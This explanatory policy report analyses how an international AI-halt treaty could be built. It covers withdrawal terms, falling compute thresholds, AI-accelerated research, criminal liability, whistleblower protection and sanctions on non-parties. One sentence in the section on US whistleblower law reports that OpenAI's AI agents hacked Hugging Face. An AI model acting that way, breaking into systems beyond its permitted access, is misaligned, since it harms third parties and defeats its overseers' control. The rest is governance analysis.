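MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must place all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they found in earlier treaties.

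Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving an agreement and does not require the departing state to give up its chips. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, none of which can switch off another's chips. A country outside the agreement then acquires enough chips to train at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party with a longer notice period might still be waiting to leave when the outsider caught up. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months.

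The two periods differ because they protect against different dangers. Finke wants a party to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes it, while Scher and colleagues want the other parties to have time to disarm a state that leaves. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. This brings the two positions closer, because no party needs to leave quickly if the remaining parties can stop outsiders.

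Four months is fairly short notice for withdrawing from a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons twelve.

In an AI agreement, whether a departing state keeps its chips matters more than how much notice it must give. A state that left with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within 23 days of its notice running out. Other governments would have the four months before that to change its mind, resume their own development or prepare to use force. They could have years if the state had surrendered its chips, because it would first have to obtain or make new ones.

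The surrender rule would be hard to apply to the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because each could veto any arrangement for its own chips. The draft also allows off-switches under the Council's control, but neither country could use them against the other without that country's consent. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, mutual kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but their draft does not include it. Both governments would have to install these switches while they still trusted the agreement.

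An expiry date can have the same effect as every party withdrawing at once. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke recognises that developers who expected it to end would use the final months to prepare. A party could legally stockpile chips and plan its next training run, then start on the day the limits lapsed. The agreement would need to restrict those preparations too, or every party would reach the expiry date with a much shorter breakout time than when it signed.

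## How better algorithms make a compute threshold harder to enforce

A violator's breakout time depends on how much computing the forbidden capability takes, and that amount falls every year. Researchers find better training methods and prepare better data, so a new model can match an older one with fewer operations. This is usually called algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers "software progress" because better data may account for most of the gain.

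Scher and colleagues assume in MIRI's draft agreement that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, right at the draft's ceiling, would take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. It would fit under 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the original amount, after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP and clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to perform 10²². In a little over four years, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a capability at the edge of the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, putting it within reach of unmonitored chips.

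Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of training a model to a given level would fall by almost three quarters annually.

### Newer estimates of the yearly gain

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage that produces a model's basic version. Most later estimates are higher, and all of them are very uncertain.

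The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about sixfold using its main statistical method. Direct comparisons between individual models in the same paper gave a median of tenfold, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers considered that method unreliable.

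Aaron Scher, who is listed first on MIRI's draft, made a larger revision in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covered models from 2023 to 2025, included the training that follows pre-training, and estimated progress at 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the trends. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and warned that the guess might change from one day to the next.

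| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time for the cluster needed to shrink from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 18 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 13 months | 7 months |

Scher's higher figures measure catch-up, meaning how little compute a later model needs to match what an earlier one could do. They suit a threshold meant to keep a known danger out of reach, but may be too high for one aimed at superintelligence, which nobody has built. Some catch-up comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Estimates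 usually leave out the compute used for the larger model. During a halt, a violator could use distillation to copy existing models, but could not expect it alone to produce a more capable one.

Some evidence also suggests that a compute cap would itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more compute, which a cap would prevent.

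This is encouraging for drafters, but the evidence is limited. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Even so, the extrapolation gives a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in under six years. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more likely explanation than scale. Drafters who expect this hundredfold drop to take 4.2 years should also prepare for it to take two.

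Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but this is the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that such prices fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed only about threefold to better algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result beside the older threefold estimate for training and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similarity of these three figures is not independent agreement, because they don't all measure the same thing.

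### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first enforcement task to become unmanageable.

Better algorithms do less to weaken the tracking of new chips and checks on how known ones are used, because inspectors already know where to look. New chips come from a handful of factories, regardless of how buyers plan to use them. If inspectors control a data centre, they can cut its power as a last resort, even when the forbidden run is small. Enforcement would still cost more as more owners became able to break the rules.

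Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. If a government hides a site deliberately, other states cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research and reflects only public methods. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

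Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in just under four months, and other states would have a fair chance of noticing a site that large. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips could do the same job in the same time after 2.1 years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, that would be possible after one year. Satellite imagery could therefore help enforce a treaty's threshold at first but stop being useful for this before the first review conference.

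Better algorithms also require a more thorough initial search for old chips, because a cluster that is harmless when the agreement is signed may be dangerous two years later. The search must be thorough enough that any chips it misses will stay harmless until the agreement ends or the chips stop working.

### Four ways to respond

| Response | Power it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Monitoring and licensing of smaller operators | Small sites are the hardest to find |
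| Control more kinds of hardware | Monitoring and export bans for ordinary computing equipment | Affects many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI |
| Regulate by capability | Licensing based on tests, with authority to stop or withdraw a model | Tests come after at least part of the training |
| Restrict research | Licensing of research and monitoring of researchers | Hard to define and to verify |

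Lowering the threshold requires no new enforcement powers, but it applies the existing ones to many more people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. With a cutoff of 100 kilowatts, the count rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. If the threshold kept falling, it would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

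Drafters can delay this by setting a low initial ceiling. If they set it at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous, it would remain low enough for 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or nine months if it grows 20-fold each year. They also need to know when to lower it. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would show how capable models trained with that much compute have become.

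Controlling more hardware would address training on equipment that isn't sold for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to commit a violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes somewhat further, requiring approval for exports to non-parties of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which covers far more than AI chips. It also counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. Each extension brings more of the ordinary electronics trade under the treaty.

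**Regulating by capability** avoids the moving threshold, because a dangerous model breaks the rule however little computing it took. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. Capability tests therefore work best as a backup to a compute limit. They can catch a declared model that turns out to be unexpectedly strong, but not a model the regulator has not discovered.

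### The case for and against restricting research

The three measures above respond to better algorithms after someone has found them, while a research ban tries to slow their discovery. Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, AI could keep advancing through better algorithms.

A regulator can plan for a steady threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer delivered about two years of progress in one step, and the next such discovery might come without warning. More discoveries of that size seem possible, since today's models need far more data than a person does to learn something, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

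They also think a ban could work without constant policing. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, so ending funding and publication would discourage many of them. Inspectors would also have a fairly objective check, because larger training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in a declared run would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

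Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither case involved an industry as large as AI, and courts have never clearly tested the American secrecy rule. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether the rule violates free speech.

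The strongest practical objection is that the ban would have to be much wider than it sounds. If better data drives most of the progress, a ban that covered only algorithms would miss the main source of it. The draft addresses this by including the selection and generation of data among the methods used to create frontier models. But preparing data is a big business. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Officials would have to distinguish data work that improves a permitted medical model from data work that makes AI more capable in general.

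A ban may also achieve less than its supporters expect. If most past algorithmic gains depended on larger training runs, a compute cap would already prevent many future ones. Researchers also need large runs to test their ideas, since methods that look good at a small scale often work less well at a larger one. Nobody has measured how much a ban would add to the effect of a cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

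Even a partly effective ban could still provide useful extra time. If it slowed yearly algorithmic gains from tenfold to threefold, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take 4.2 years instead of two. If it slowed them from threefold to 1.7-fold, the fall would take more than eight years instead of 4.2.

The length of the agreement matters more than any of these arguments. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the gain after two years is ninefold, which drafters could offset by setting a low ceiling at the start. After twenty years the gain is about 3.5 billionfold, which no ceiling could offset. Research restrictions are therefore optional for a short pause, provided progress is not much faster than threefold a year, but a halt lasting decades needs them or some other reason to expect algorithms to stop improving.

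### When models do the research

Interviews, employment records and auditors can reveal restricted research only if people do the research. MIRI's draft focuses on training and leaves most uses of existing models unrestricted, because Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much AI research.

By late 2026 that assumption looked out of date. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an eleven-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more.

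The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

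Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI progress comes from more training compute and more efficient training. If overall progress is twice as fast but compute growth has not sped up, efficiency, which weakens a compute threshold, must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The draft assumes that efficiency triples each year, so the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. With the faster growth, this would take between 1.4 and 1.7 years. This illustration is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone could match the pace inside one company with enormous computing power for experiments.

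*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and expects AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. On this forecast, the deal between the United States and China that the forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, places in 2029 in its Plan A would come too late to prevent such systems from existing. The forecasters now call for an industry-wide pause first.

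An agreement signed today would therefore have to deal with what people ask models to do. The technical measures in MIRI's draft are not designed for this. Slow connections between chips, for example, would not stop someone from using an existing model to look for a better training algorithm. AI companies already monitor use for signs that someone wants help with a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that monitoring is. They expect monitoring to become harder as models improve, and perhaps impossible.

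Limiting experiments would help somewhat, because a model that proposes a new method still needs chips to test it. Cotra assumes in a simple calculation that computing for experiments matters about as much as researchers' labour. The draft's monitoring would cover large tests but not small ones. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing at which that monitoring begins.

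Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the figures include the company's internal models. A regulator that tested models just before their release could miss months in which a developer used them for research.

All of this still counts as monitoring on the scale of powers, but it covers people who only use AI as well as those who build it. A narrower rule might require records, or a licence, only for large groups of AI agents working on AI development. Inspectors would then have to read enough of the agents' work to know what it was for, including work that companies consider their most valuable secret. If a government refused them that access, the draft's existing rule would require the operator to switch the chips off.

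## Domestic criminal law, personal liability and whistleblowers

A treaty binds states, but companies own most AI chips and individual researchers write the code that runs on them. If a company in California exceeded a treaty's compute limit, the other parties could complain to the US government, but no American court could punish the company unless American law also contained the limit. Each party therefore has to write the rules into its own law and assign an agency to enforce them.

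National law also determines what happens to an employee who reports a hidden project. Whistleblowing is one of the few ways to detect a breach without new technology, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on it.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can apply to individuals through domestic law. Each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do, and must pass penal legislation to back the ban. It must also apply those penalties to its citizens abroad. The OPCW, which administers the convention, says the penalties can be criminal or administrative, so they need not include prison.

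Most countries have complied, though many only partly. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of 193 parties have some implementing law, up from 142 in 2013, and 130 have laws covering all the basic measures, up from 107. Twenty-seven parties have reported no law, and only nine of them answered the latest request for information. These figures rely on what governments report and don't measure whether the laws are enforced.

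Countries have been slower to update their laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals changed in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 parties had put the changes into domestic law. Another 12 were in the process of doing so, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW.

An AI treaty would need updates more often than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Some countries' chemical laws refer directly to the convention's list, and an AI law could refer to the treaty's current threshold in the same way. This could be unfair in criminal cases, because the director-general in MIRI's draft agreement can change a threshold immediately, and a legal training run could become a crime within a day. Governments could avoid this by prosecuting only developers who continue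 after being ordered to stop.

Gaps in national law would weaken a research ban more than a compute limit. A country with no large data centres could take years to pass a compute law with little danger, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could move there to escape a research ban.

### What MIRI's draft asks of each country

Article VIII of the draft requires each state to prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues give an example in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not explicitly require states to punish their citizens for breaking the rules abroad.

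Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the restrictions and tells them where the limits are. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Penalties must be proportionate to the offence and severe enough to deter, but the draft sets no amounts. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed fines and prison for unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets.

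American and Chinese officials checking the ban could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring areas. The interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence would discourage people from revealing a project it was hiding. The two countries could also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, such as former AI companies. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations two resident inspectors at each of the country's nuclear plants.

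Officials would also track where these researchers work, which could help governments offer them other jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so they had less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers put out of work by a ban might need similar help.

Tracking would work for a few thousand known experts but would miss many newcomers. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

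### Who would face punishment

The main argument for personal liability is that a company racing to build superintelligence might treat a fine as a cost of business. Its shareholders would bear the fine, but its managers and researchers would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

MIRI's draft directs its penalties at researchers and organisations, without singling out executives. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's licensing plan, would let regulators pursue criminal charges against developers. Under MIRI's draft, a scientist could commit an offence by publishing a better training method, while *A Narrow Path* mainly covers people who build or run AI systems without permission. Staff at MAGIC, the proposed monopoly laboratory, would risk prison for leaking secrets, which could also deter them from warning outsiders that the laboratory had become unsafe.

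Personal liability can discourage reporting in another way, because an engineer who worked on an illegal training run may have to confess to a crime to report it. MIRI's draft lists criminal action among the forms of retaliation it forbids, but does not specify whether this protects whistleblowers from prosecution for their own part in the offence. An explicit promise of immunity or a lighter sentence would make reporting safer.

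A footnote in the draft suggests that governments explore making it a crime against humanity for a researcher to pursue superintelligence deliberately "at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty defines such crimes, could in principle prosecute people whose own government protects them. However, neither the United States nor China has joined the court, and either could veto a UN Security Council referral. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent, because many people who want to build superintelligence believe it would benefit humanity.

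### How Article X would protect whistleblowers

Imagine a technician who helps install undeclared AI chips at a military site. Article X would cover the technician, since it protects employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with important information. It also covers family members and close associates who help or are at risk. The report must be credible and made in good faith, and must concern a breach of the agreement or another serious risk of human extinction. The protection would work as follows:

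1. The technician contacts the treaty's technical body or a government through a confidential channel, anonymously if the channel allows it.
2. Any contract that forbids the report, such as a non-disclosure agreement, becomes unenforceable to that extent.
3. Governments must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence. Mistreating a whistleblower breaches the agreement, and the Executive Council can respond with measures such as sanctions.
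4. Governments offer the technician and the technician's family asylum or similar protection, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit.

The United States has offered this kind of refuge before. A 1949 law allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need to be amended or supplemented so that AI whistleblowers qualify.

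The reporting channel could expose whistleblowers to the governments they accuse. Article X provides for protecting their identities, but the technical body must pass everything, including their reports, to the United States and China. If the technician reported a Chinese site, the Chinese government would receive the report. Removing the technician's name might not help if only a dozen people knew about the chips. A safer rule would withhold the report from the accused government at least until the technician was out of its reach. Either country could also veto a finding that it had mistreated a whistleblower.

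Article X protects reports to governments and treaty bodies, but not to the press. Publicity can matter, however. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

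Making secrecy clauses unenforceable may not be enough, because employees often do not know that they can ignore them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore has a rule that makes it a violation to impose such a clause at all. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. MIRI's draft has no such rule, but national laws could add one.

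### Whether to pay for information

Article X offers no financial rewards. Scher and colleagues mention them as an option but warn that people may see them as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

American financial regulators have rewarded whistleblowers for more than a decade. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC had awarded more than $2 billion by late 2024. Since the SEC pays only after successful enforcement, the total is good evidence that whistleblowers supply useful information, though some might have come forward without a reward. The programme also pays outsiders, which would suit AI because many of the people who test models are not employees.

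This model would work better for breaches by companies than by states. A regulator can pay an informant out of a company's fine, but a government that hides a data centre is unlikely to pay a fine. Defection is also much less of a concern when an American reports an American company to an American agency. A treaty could encourage rewards for such reports and leave payments for state secrets to intelligence agencies.

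Rewards might also attract false reports, which could waste inspectors' time. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

### Existing law in the United States, California and the EU

| Law or proposal | Reports about AI that it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Senate bill, also proposed as an amendment to the defence bill |
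| Great American AI Act (US) | Violations of federal law | Discussion draft in mid-2026 |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Infringements of the Act | Adopted in 2024 |

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, by default, no US federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, although some industries, such as railways, have their own statutes. State laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they may not protect someone who warns about a dangerous but legal AI project. Sayidali and colleagues doubt that the law would clearly have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned officials before the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

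The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would fill much of this gap. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days, go to a federal court. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive them, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add criminal penalties for retaliation and fines of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for organisations.

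In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. Unpaid outside testers would still have no protection, although MIRI's draft would cover them. It is unclear whether the proposals would stop a company from taking back a whistleblower's shares.

The Great American AI Act is weaker on this point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that it protects only reports of federal violations, which state laws already largely protect. The Act would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, possibly including California's act.

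California's protection is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. The gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal should be smaller there, because the Act already places safety duties on developers of the largest models.

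A treaty would narrow this gap everywhere, because reporting an illegal training run would then count as reporting a crime. Congress is not close to creating such a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, but no vote was scheduled as of September, according to a survey of the AI bills in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

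### Secret projects, weak courts and free speech

National law offers little protection against a government that decides to cheat, because the government controls the police and prosecutors and can use its secrecy laws against anyone who talks. Whistleblowers would then have to rely on anonymous channels and on getting out of the country. Scher and colleagues hope that some people inside secret projects will report the projects because they fear superintelligence.

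Where courts are not independent, a government may be able to enforce a secrecy clause that is legally void. A government could also accuse a critic of conducting prohibited research and hold the trial in secret on the grounds that the evidence was dangerous. Article IX gives the accused no appeal to anyone outside the country.

Democracies have a different problem, because a court might strike down a ban on publishing or teaching AI methods. That would leave the country in breach of the treaty even if its government wanted to comply. American law already allows some limits on technical information. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. But those orders apply to individual patent applications, and the broader secrecy rule for nuclear weapons has not been tested in court.

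Criminal law also needs narrower definitions than whistleblower law, because a broad definition protects more whistleblowers but could expose scientists doing harmless work to prosecution if used in a criminal law. An earlier version of MIRI's draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, adapted its definition of AI from Grassley's bill and acknowledged that the definition might be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers. MIRI's draft would let researchers ask the technical body where the limits are, and governments could promise not to prosecute anyone who relied on the body's written answer.

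### Which of these powers every design needs

National implementing law is part of the common core. Even a design with a strong international agency needs it, because inspectors need a legal right to enter private buildings and someone has to enforce licence refusals. Only a singleton could do without it, by policing companies and individuals directly. The penalties must be large enough to deter a rich company, but the treaty can let governments choose between fines and prison.

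Whistleblower protection should be a core part of any agreement that a hidden project could defeat. It is cheap, and countries can introduce it before they agree on a treaty. A certification scheme that only keeps unsafe products out of members' markets could work without it.

An agreement that limits only compute does not need criminal liability for individual researchers, employment tracking or embedded auditors. A research ban would be very hard to enforce without some of these measures, because a small team may have no data centre for inspectors to find. Rewards for whistleblowers could bring in more reports under either kind of agreement, but neither kind requires such rewards. A new crime against humanity is also optional, and would add little unless American and Chinese courts were willing to try their own citizens for it.

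## Pressure on countries that do not join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly in writing. If Brazil stayed out of an agreement that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and a Brazilian company trained a model above that limit, neither Brazil nor the company would have breached the agreement.

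The parties could respond by changing their own conduct towards Brazil, for example by refusing to sell it chips, or by going to the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member. The United States and China could use their vetoes there to block action against themselves, and any permanent member would probably block action against a country it wanted to protect. Binding decisions can also fail to change a country's behaviour. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

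A government can also accept a treaty's rules without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Without one, Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, would fall outside the AI agreement.

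### The tools, from shared benefits to visa bans

Treaties often contain rules about countries that do not join. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), the most common require parties to encourage others to join, or to restrict trade with outsiders that do not meet the treaty's requirements. AI proposals use both methods. Belfield, for example, describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that had not passed international safeguards. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote MIRI's draft agreement, has published a separate explanation of how its coalition would treat outsiders.

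| Tool | Designs that use it |
|---|---|
| Shared benefits for members | MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI, Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, MIRI's draft agreement |
| Denial of chips or chip-making equipment | MIRI's draft agreement, MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI, Secure Chips Agreement, Keep the Future Human, Compute Pause Button, jurisdictional certification |
| Denial of cloud access | Cass-Beggs and colleagues' laboratory; an option in MIRI's draft agreement |
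| Bans on trade in AI products | Jurisdictional certification, Intelsat for AGI; MIRI's team also recommends them |
| Financial sanctions and visa bans | MIRI's draft agreement |

Every tool below the first row is a sanction. The tools are ordered by how far their pressure spreads beyond AI, so a country with a large AI industry might still fear a chip embargo more than visa bans.

MIRI's team warns that members have to pay for monitoring outsiders. This cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it, so the team wants the United States, China and other large economies to join early and do much of the initial work. The benefits of joining may matter most to small countries. Poorer members would get technical help and a share of the coalition's computing power for uses such as medicine.

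### What MIRI's draft reserves for members

Article I of the draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, the article cannot make it illegal for a non-party to keep chips it already has. It can only commit the parties to cutting off the non-party's supply.

Under the draft, members must presume that any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party is forbidden. Their other duties towards non-parties are looser. Each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by others to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. A member could therefore stay out of a wider trade embargo, as long as it did not help the target evade it. The draft also encourages, but does not oblige, members to look for dangerous projects in non-party countries.

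Under this division, a country with no chip industry gives up little by joining, since it has little to withhold. The embargo therefore depends on the few countries that make chips and their components.

Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries through the cloud, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list banning these rentals, and banning non-parties from using members' AI models online, as possible further steps. There is a good case for allowing rentals at first, because a country that can rent computing power has less reason to build its own supply, and inspectors can see what it does with the rented chips.

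### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The best-known example of trade pressure in an environmental treaty is the Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the original rules in UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty also could not export the chemicals to non-parties. The parties would also list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of them from non-parties, unless a party objected to the list.

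These restrictions, according to Brack, did not apply to a non-party if it submitted data and the parties found that it complied with the controls. Under the later text, a country that has joined the treaty but not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, according to UNEP. An AI agreement could copy both rules by letting a non-party buy chips if it opened its data centres to inspectors, and by cutting off chips to a member that rejected a lower compute threshold.

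Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade bans probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Brack reports that negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the bans. Some mainly wanted to increase membership, while others wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Money also mattered. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* describes considerable concern during the negotiations about whether developing countries could afford to comply, and a fund later covered many of their costs. Smugglers also evaded the bans and built a thriving black market in ozone-depleting chemicals.

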